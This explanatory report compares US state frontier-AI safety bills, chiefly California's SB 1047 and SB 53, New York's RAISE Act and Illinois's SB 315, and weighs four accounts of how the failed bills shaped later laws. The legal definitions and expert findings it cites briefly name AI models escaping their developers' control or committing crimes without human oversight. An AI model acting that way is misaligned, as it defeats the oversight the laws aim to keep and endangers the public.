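# What state AI safety bills changed after they failed or were vetoed

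## The bills and what became of them

Since 2024, lawmakers in several American states have written bills to address the risk that a highly capable artificial intelligence model, known as a frontier model, could contribute to a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human is directing. The bills apply to the companies that train these models. Most require a company to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. The policy-tracking firm MultiState, in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), counted well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and more than 100 new laws. Only a handful of bills deal with catastrophic harm from frontier models.

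California, New York and Illinois now have AI safety laws. California's governor vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed a milder bill by the same senator exactly a year later. New York's governor signed a bill on the understanding that the legislature would then replace its text. Along the way, one whole bill failed and many clauses were cut from the bills that survived. People disagree about how those lost texts affected later laws, AI companies' conduct and Congress, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what each bill said and when.

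### Why the states moved first

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when California took up the subject, and still had not when Illinois acted in July 2026. The nearest thing to a federal rule was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most state bills still use that order's computing threshold to measure a model's size, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration has preferred deregulation and has tried to stop the states from setting their own rules. In mid-2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, then dropped it. New York's legislature passed its bill during that debate.

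Both governors cited federal inaction as a reason for states to act. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom (2024) rejected the argument that California has no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed their unwillingness on special interests that profit from having no regulation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The gap in federal law was real, although governors have a strong incentive to point to it.

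California also had an advantage over other states because its laws apply to companies based there, which include much of the AI industry. Newsom wrote in his message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York and Illinois rely instead on companies wanting to do business in their states. The New York law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state.

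### From bill to law

According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, passed the Senate on 21 May and passed the Assembly on 28 August. The Senate approved the final version a day later, since both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the governor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

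The California legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists vetoed bills with the number of votes needed in the Senate, 27 of 40. The same rule requires 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with 48, and the legislature did not override its veto.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) passed both chambers on 12 June 2025, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) shows that it did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, which left half a year for bargaining. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's new law or veto the bill. She and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, instead settled on a chapter amendment, a procedure in which the governor signs the bill as it stands and the legislature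 then passes a second bill that rewrites it on agreed terms. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the rewrite on 27 March 2026.

The second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the article that the December law created and replaces it with a new one. "The RAISE Act" can therefore refer to two quite different documents, and commentators do not always make clear which one they mean. The timing can also be confusing. In *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison updated in August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG still describes the rewrite as moving through the legislature.

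Illinois's SB 315 took the shortest path to becoming law. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate on 21 May 2026, after four floor amendments, and cleared the General Assembly on 29 May. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

| Bill | What it does, or would have done | Main dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety frameworks, annual outside audits and a shutdown capability for the costliest models; no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | Final passage 29 August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. |
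| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. | Signature 29 September 2025 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026. |
| New York RAISE Act | As passed, it also barred the release of unsafe models. As rewritten, it largely follows SB 53, with faster incident reports and an oversight office. | Passage 12 June 2025; signature 19 December 2025; rewrite 27 March 2026 | Law; the rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
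| Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53, plus a compulsory annual audit by an outside body. | Passage 29 May 2026; signature 6 July 2026 | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028. |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Safety frameworks and compulsory outside audits, for developers above certain spending levels. | No final passage by June 2026 | Pending in June 2026, according to CSIS. |
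| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Close to SB 53; outside audits stay optional. | No final passage by June 2026 | Pending in June 2026, according to CSIS. |

The Illinois effective dates come from the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Michigan and Massachusetts bills will lapse if they do not pass before their legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of 2027. In June, CSIS judged that the Michigan bill was not close to final approval.

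The table also shows a change of approach over time. SB 1047 tried to hold developers responsible for how dangerous their models were, while the later bills mostly require them to disclose what they are doing about the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025), written while this shift was under way, described it as a move from liability toward transparency and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

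### Which companies the laws cover

The three enacted laws define their core terms in almost the same words. California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

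That number is a count of total operations. The abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either floating-point operations or floating-point operations per second, and CSIS defines it the second way, which is wrong for these laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used both measures. It set its threshold for models at 10^26 total operations and placed duties on the owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster one-tenth as fast would need nearly four months, but the bill would have treated the two resulting models alike.

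The count also includes computation that the developer does after the first round of training. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model above the threshold.

A second test is the company's revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties, above all the safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers.

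Three invented companies show how the tests combine:

- Alder trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $3 billion last year. It is a large frontier developer and owes everything the laws require.
- Birch is a young company that spent $150 million training a model of the same size and earned $40 million. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it need not write a safety framework.
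- Cedar earns $2 billion a year selling legal software that runs on Alder's model. The laws do not cover it at all, because it has trained no frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine makes this point about New York in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026): companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are outside the act.

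SB 1047 would have treated Birch just like Alder because it had no revenue test. A company would have owed the full set of duties if the computing for a model cost more than $100 million, however little the company earned. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, used the same cost test. The switch from model cost to company revenue is one of the clearer gains that small developers made between 2024 and 2026. Michigan's bill still goes by spending. It would cover a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous twelve months. CSIS reads those figures as an attempt to catch cheap but capable systems like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported cost of about $6 million.

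In his veto message, Newsom criticized thresholds like this, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones and that a law aimed only at size could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later still uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its preamble acknowledges that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and leaves them to later legislation.

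The number of models over the line is uncertain. CSIS, relying on the research group Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. That count is best taken as a minimum for its date, because it relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute and includes no Anthropic models, even though the same report describes how the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in April 2026. KPMG thought in August that only a few companies and models might meet the tests, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

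### How much harm counts as catastrophic

The laws' third threshold determines which dangers a covered company must consider. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

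Each part of the definition narrows it. A chatbot that helped thousands of swindlers steal $2 billion in unconnected frauds would probably not meet it, because there would be no single incident. Nor would a model that repeated weapons information already available elsewhere in much the same form, because the laws expressly exclude that. But nobody has to have died for the definition to apply. It concerns a risk, which a developer has to assess and manage before anything happens.

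The earlier bills set different thresholds. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties (with no number given), at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of incident, or other comparably serious harms. The RAISE Act as passed set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor's rewrite lowered the casualty figure to the one in California's law, so on this one point the negotiated law covers more than the bill it replaced.

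### What it means for a bill to fail

SB 1047 is the only bill in the table that a governor vetoed. A veto rejects the whole bill, including clauses that nobody opposed. SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and its protections for employees who report dangers were lost this way, and both returned in SB 53. A governor also has to explain a veto. In his message, Newsom accepted that safety protocols are necessary but objected to the way the bill chose its targets, and anyone drafting a successor bill could work from that explanation.

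Most failed bills die because a committee never votes on them or the session ends. No one has to give a reason, and the cause may be powerful opponents or merely that lawmakers were busy with the budget. This makes it much harder to tell what anyone learned from the bill. The same will be true of the Michigan and Massachusetts bills if they lapse.

Provisions can also fail when the bill itself becomes law, and these are easy to miss because the bill passed. The RAISE Act lost provisions at two stages. Bores's original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were gone before the legislature voted in June 2025. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was still in the bill at that vote, but the chapter amendment removed it. In California, lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before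 final passage.

Bores's office said the whistleblower section was removed because New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in it, MultiState reports. CSIS calls the deletion a missed opportunity. Whether employees lost any protection depends on how far the older law reaches, which can't be determined by comparing the two versions of the bill.

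## Four accounts of what the failed bills did

People disagree about whether the clauses dropped from failed bills affected later laws and company policies, and comparing versions of a bill can't settle the question. Some argue that the failed bills shaped all the later laws and policies. Others think that AI companies had already adopted the practices and lawmakers merely wrote them down. A more pessimistic group believes the failures did damage, because later bills required less and opponents organised against state AI law in general. Some researchers think that one small circle of people shaped both the bills and the companies' policies, in which case the bills and policies may not have influenced each other.

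Few people hold only one of these views. Senator Wiener, for example, has argued both that SB 1047 forced companies to be more specific and that it only put their existing promises into law. The views are also compatible, since a clause on whistleblowers and a clause on audits can have different histories.

### The bills set the terms

On the day of the veto, Wiener called it a setback but argued that the fight had already achieved something. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the major AI labs "were forced to get specific" about the protections they could offer the public. Three advocacy groups had sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. In their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the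 bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". Even Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi, that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

Starting a conversation is a modest effect, and more specific letters to legislators don't necessarily change what laboratories do. There is a stronger argument that a failed bill shaped the text of the next law. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed how SB 1047 became SB 53 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy. Wiener said the new bill began with the two least controversial parts of the old one, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. He left the rest open until a working group that Newsom set up after the veto had reported, then added several of its recommendations. SB 1047 was a liability bill, under which a company that skipped its safety testing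 could be held liable if something went wrong. "That didn't fly", Wiener said, so SB 53 became largely a transparency law.

On this account, even the defeat was useful, because without the bill and its veto there would have been no working group. While SB 53 was on the governor's desk, Wiener's office gave a simpler account in its release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. That was sensible politics, but it makes credit harder to assign.

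Pluribus News reported that New York's RAISE Act borrowed elements from California's SB 1047. Assemblymember Bores described his version as "simplified and streamlined" but focused on the same problem. He said in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from before the bill passed, that he had chosen a $100 million threshold because people had objected that earlier regulation would cover startups. This is a small example of a drafter learning from a failed bill, but an imperfect one, because SB 1047's final text also had a $100 million threshold.

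The most persuasive account comes from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who publicly opposed laws like SB 1047 and so had less reason than a sponsor to praise the bill. He said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was an idea that "came out of the bill" and was "pretty smart". After the veto, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, in a post that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. All three have since become law in at least one state.

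### The companies came first

CSIS compared the state bills with international rules and voluntary industry commitments and found that the strictest bills had stalled while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". If that is right, legislatures mostly wrote into law what the larger companies had already settled on.

For years, supporters of the bills had argued that they mostly required what developers already did or had agreed to do. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) records their claim that SB 1047 merely formalised voluntary commitments most developers had already made, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025), Bores said of the companies, "Most of them are already mostly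 in compliance". When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI models, Bores and Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsors, argued that this proved their own bill was feasible (*Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, 2025).

These statements need discounting because sponsors want a pending bill to look like a small burden and a recently failed one to have mattered. Before September 2024, SB 1047's supporters stressed how little it would change, and afterwards they stressed how much it had changed.

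The new laws may resemble companies' promises more than their actual practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them 34 percent.

The companies' opposition also needs explaining. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the heads of the major labs had promised safety testing in Congress, in Seoul and at the White House, but when he tried to put it in statute, "now they all hate that". One explanation is that a promise is more burdensome when it can be enforced. Fortune (2024) noted before the veto that the commitments of Google, Meta and OpenAI were voluntary, while the bill would attach legal obligations to them. OpenAI's stated objection was that national security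 risks were a matter for Congress, according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*. The companies may also have objected because SB 1047 went beyond their promises, most obviously in its shutdown provision, which the later laws in California, New York and Illinois left out. This last explanation fits best with the idea that law followed practice.

A law that only requires what companies already do could still discourage them from doing less later. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that a company two months behind its rivals might be tempted to skip a test in its own safety plan, and that a legal minimum would remove that incentive.

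### Failure did harm

Soon after the veto, Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, argued that it had left supporters of AI safety law with "all the harms of a polarised debate and still no law". Until then, they could present safety rules as common sense that even the companies accepted. The fight over SB 1047 drew industry, open-source developers and sceptical academics into a coalition that would be ready for the next bill. The veto also gave politicians elsewhere an excuse not to pass such a law, since California had not done so despite its taste for regulation and its closeness to the AI industry. And it raised doubts about whether California would help to enforce anyone else's rules. On that last point, Leicht thought advocates were worse off than if Newsom had signed the bill or if nobody had introduced it.

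Opponents' words support part of this. The newsletter From the New World said "We should make laws like SB 1047 illegal" and announced a draft federal bill to override such state laws, which the newsletter's author had written with Ball and another colleague. The industry group Tech:NYC published *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure*, a list of objections for the next state to consider. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political spending groups, to support candidates friendly to AI. The network's first target was Bores.

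The other half of the argument concerns what later bills required. The frontier bills that became law were milder than SB 1047, although Astral Codex Ten reported that some of SB 1047's supporters had warned that it was the best deal the industry would ever get and that the next bill would be much harsher. When Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, a source told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling". CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward SB 53 once California had enacted it. Illinois only partly fits this view, since its law follows SB 53 closely but adds the compulsory audit that California had dropped.

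Leicht conceded that the battle lines would have hardened even if Newsom had signed, so that harm came from the fight over an ambitious bill, not from its defeat. The separate claim that the defeat led to weaker successors assumes that something stronger than SB 53 could have passed without the defeat. If the realistic alternative was no law, SB 53 is a gain.

Leicht's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected the veto to make compute thresholds an easy target, yet all three enacted laws have one. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction of a poisoned debate, although the bargaining afterwards removed much of the bill. Observers disagree about how the super PAC affected that bargaining. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht thought its attacks on Bores had "quite plausibly guaranteed" that the bill would be signed, while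 one of Lapowsky's sources thought the super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's conditional signature is consistent with both views.

### The same people shaped both

State bills, the EU's code and the companies' voluntary commitments share the core idea that a developer should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks of its models. CSIS names Biden's 2023 executive order as the first internationally influential document, and argues that the later texts developed together through "parallel cross-pollinating processes involving similar stakeholders", which it calls coevolution. It thinks the more familiar explanation, the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because global companies adopt them everywhere, is probably wrong for frontier AI.

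Its evidence is largely that many of the same people and organizations were involved in both the US and Europe. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto and that SB 53 drew on. Many of the same advocacy groups took part in the US and Europe, some with the same philanthropic funders. Because so few companies can afford to build frontier models, lawmakers everywhere heard from the same ones.

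The bills' histories are consistent with this account. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 grew out of dinners and salons in San Francisco, where people working at AI labs and startups worried that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was also Elon Musk's safety adviser at xAI, according to Astral Codex Ten. The sponsoring groups said more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies supported the bill. In New York, Bores told City & State that all the major companies had seen one or two drafts of the RAISE Act and that he took their feedback into account.

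All this makes it hard to think of lawmakers and companies as two separate camps, one of which must have moved first, but it does not establish that the bills had no influence of their own. Bengio may have taken arguments from the SB 1047 fight into the work on the EU code, in which case the failed bill affected the code through him, or he may have brought views he had held for years to both. His appointments can't show which happened. CSIS's term also allows for more influence than a strict common-origin theory, since things that coevolve change one another, and CSIS writes that the state bills influenced one another as they moved through the legislatures.

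### What to look for

The four accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about evidence that one can check.

| Evidence | The bills set the terms | The companies came first | Failure did harm | The same people shaped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Companies change their policies after a bill appears. | Company practice is in place before anyone drafts the bill. | Bills shrink and opponents organise after the defeat. | Bills and policies change at about the same time, and neither regularly leads. |
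| Provisions that no company practised | Some return in successor bills and become law. | They drop out. | They drop out, even if they had support before the fight. | They survive where the shared experts favour them, in laws and voluntary codes alike. |
| Explicit citation | Lawmakers and companies give the bill as a reason for acting. | Lawmakers give company commitments as their source. | Opponents give the bill as a reason to block others. | Everyone cites the same experts, reports and earlier orders. |
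| Companies outside a bill's reach | They change less than companies the bill covers. | They adopt the practices whether or not a bill covers them. | They oppose the bill anyway, for fear of the next one. | They act if they belong to the same circle. |

Provisions that went beyond existing practice are the most useful tests, because the first two columns have opposite answers for them. CalCompute is a clear example, since no company had a practice of running a public computing cluster for the state. Astral Codex Ten traces the idea to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit outside the AI safety world. CalCompute came back in SB 53, so here the failed bill clearly shaped the later law. But CalCompute is a subsidy for researchers and startups, so its survival is weak evidence about duties that cost companies money. Compulsory outside audits, which became law in Illinois,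 are a harder and more important test.

Companies that a bill does not cover are a rough comparison group. California's law does not require Birch, the invented company with a large model and little revenue, to write a safety framework. If real companies like Birch publish frameworks as often as the large companies the law covers, the law is probably not why the large companies publish them. The comparison is rough because a small company may publish a framework because it expects the law to apply to it later, or because its customers ask for one.

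The veto allows another comparison, because California had no frontier safety law in force for the next fifteen months. Companies that had been acting out of fear of SB 1047 could have relaxed. If they did not, they either had other reasons or expected Wiener to try again.

### Ranking the evidence

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread, because whether the bill or the companies' promises came first depends on the starting date chosen. Companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, three months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, which might suggest that the bill prompted them. Companies had made similar promises at the White House in 2023, which is evidence against this. However, Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had published an outline of the bill about six months before introducing it and had texted the link to investors and senior people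 in tech, though hardly anyone replied.

A company that has seen a draft of a bill can also respond to it by publishing a new policy a month before the bill is introduced. Dates can still rule out a bill as the cause of a policy if the company finished the policy before anyone there could have known of the bill.

From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

1. Timing, for the reasons above.
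2. General resemblance. SB 1047 and SB 53 share a computing threshold, which looks like inheritance until one recalls that Biden's executive order had it first.
3. Contact, such as a shared author or a draft that changed hands. This shows that influence was possible.
4. A difference in behaviour between companies that a bill covers and companies that it does not, or between the months before and after a veto. Coincidence is a poorer explanation here, but with so few frontier developers one company's peculiarities can swing the result.
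5. A statement that names the bill as a reason for acting, or distinctive wording that reappears in a later text. An internal document is the best kind of statement, because its author was not trying to persuade the public. After that comes a public admission that costs the speaker something, like Ball's praise for part of a bill he disliked. A sponsor's claim of success belongs much lower. With wording, the test is whether two drafters could have arrived at it separately. Nobody coins "CalCompute" twice.

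Even copied wording shows only where a text came from, not why it was copied, and the reason can be practical. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he deliberately copied a California rule for an earlier New York bill on employees' rights to their own inventions. The tech industry supported the bill, although it limited what companies could do, because an identical rule meant no additional work. Hochul may likewise have used SB 53's text more because she wanted uniform rules than because she thought California had found the right ones.

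### Where the accounts part

The disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact, some of them about things that did not happen:

- Did any company write or change its safety framework because a bill was pending, or would it have done the same at the same time anyway?
- Did outside audits become law in Illinois because SB 1047 had put them on the table, or did lawmakers there arrive at them by another route?
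- Was SB 53 narrow because SB 1047 had failed, or because a broader bill would have met the same resistance in any year?
- When experts such as Bengio and Bommasani moved from one text to another, did they take anything with them from the failed bill?
- Would the industry have campaigned to override state AI laws if nobody had introduced SB 1047? Most state AI laws deal with other subjects, and companies had reasons to dislike some of those too.

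## What California kept and dropped after the SB 1047 veto

California is the best place to test the four accounts, because Senator Wiener wrote both bills and Governor Newsom gave written reasons for vetoing the first. The differences between the bills are easy to find but harder to explain, since Wiener's changes don't match Newsom's stated reasons for the veto.

### What SB 1047 would have required

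In the final text of SB 1047 that the Legislature passed, a developer's first duties applied before it started training a model. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to switch it off, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The framework had to describe protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for the framework, publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

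Before releasing the model or using it internally, the company would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The company could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general.

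"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court decides what a sensible company would have done. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered how good a developer's framework was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the frameworks of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that fell behind its competitors would therefore have been in a weaker legal position, even if its own practices had not changed.

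The bill also covered the owners of large computing clusters, even if they had no AI model of their own. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the owner would have had to identify the customer, record how they paid and ask whether they planned to train one.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for violations and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $15 million and $45 million. The bill would also have barred companies from using contracts to pass their liability on to customers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models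 to approve the state's regulations and guidance.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill used size to decide which models to cover, ignored how people would use them, could not adapt, and lacked an empirical basis.

Newsom's complaint about adaptability is his weakest. He wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the computing threshold and issue new guidance every year from 2027, which made it more adaptable than most statutes. The cost threshold was the rigid part. However low the agency set the computing threshold, a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt, and only the legislature could have changed that figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

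Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions. He was right that a company with a large model and a low-risk product would have had the same duties as every other company the bill covered. His objection would be a good one against a law on hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but it is weaker for weapons. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can reach it, even if most customers use it to write emails.

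Newsom wanted a policy informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase he did not define. Evidence of catastrophic risk was thin in 2024, but SB 1047 would have produced some by making companies test their models and keep the results. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he must have thought that some amount of evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough, though he did not say how much.

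Newsom's objection that the bill regulated models by size drew the most attention. His premise, that a smaller model might be as dangerous as a large one, is reasonable. But it is a strange reason for a veto, because it supports a broader bill, and the veto left small models unregulated too. His argument works only if a partial law would make people complacent, and he offered no evidence that it would. Zvi wrote that he did not "buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill insufficiently comprehensive.

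A computing threshold is also practical because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training a model, but can measure what the model can do only once it exists. SB 1047 imposed duties before training, so its threshold had to be one that companies could apply in advance.

Earlier that month, Newsom had given a simpler reason, which the veto message covers in half a sentence. He told the audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

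### The expert report

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune described Li as a vocal opponent of the bill who had written that it would harm American innovation, and her AI startup had raised $230 million.

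The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued its final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", and drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies that had known about the harm their products did and kept it from the public. Their main recommendations were:

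- Companies should publish more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. An index of major developers had given them an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks.
- Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of legal action or of losing their accounts.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangers that break no law.
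- Developers should have to report harmful incidents to government, and users should be able to.
- Thresholds should fit the purpose of each rule, and government should be able to replace them as the technology changes.

Much of this overlaps with the disclosure requirements proposed in SB 1047. The report's eight principles do not include a duty of reasonable care, a ban on releasing dangerous models, a shutdown capability or checks on customers of computing clusters.

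Bommasani and colleagues also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for. They wrote that evidence had grown since the veto that models could help novices with weapons and might escape human control. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By Newsom's own test, the case for regulation was stronger in June 2025 than in September 2024, but the bill he later signed was much weaker than the one he had vetoed.

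### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, without waiting for the report, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The early version was largely a whistleblower bill, and some AI safety advocates were disappointed that it left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The bill passed the Senate on 28 May with no votes against.

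Three weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote the bill. Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors, said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments, including outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. It also wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but stressed that they would not be required to have that ability.

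Most of the cuts came in amendments dated 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The same committee's September analysis lists them. The amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue test to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the bill covered, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the requirement that companies publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally.

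A witness told the legislature that these amendments came out of negotiations with Governor Newsom's administration and others, according to a CalMatters transcript. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Nobody had voted against the bill in May, when it covered whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the opposition appeared only after the bill placed more requirements on companies.

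### Did SB 53 meet the size objection?

SB 53 mostly did not address Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and in one respect it addresses the complaint less well than SB 1047 did. Newsom had warned about "smaller, specialized models". SB 1047 applied to any AI model above its thresholds, but SB 53, in the text reproduced by GovBuddy, applies its framework and reporting duties only to models designed for general output. A specialised biology model would fall outside those duties even if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

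The revenue test is also hard to reconcile with the advice of the governor's own experts. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that training compute "should not be used alone" and might work best as an easy first filter. SB 53 combines it with a company's revenue, but they had advised against general tests of company size because small firms can build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted this passage in a letter about SB 53 and repeated the governor's objection to its predecessor, SB 1047, arguing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size".

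In some ways SB 53 covers cheaper and smaller models than SB 1047 would have. It has no $100 million cost test, so a company that trains a very large model for less must still report incidents and publish basic information about it. Its whistleblower protections also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to act on its recommendations. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold itself.

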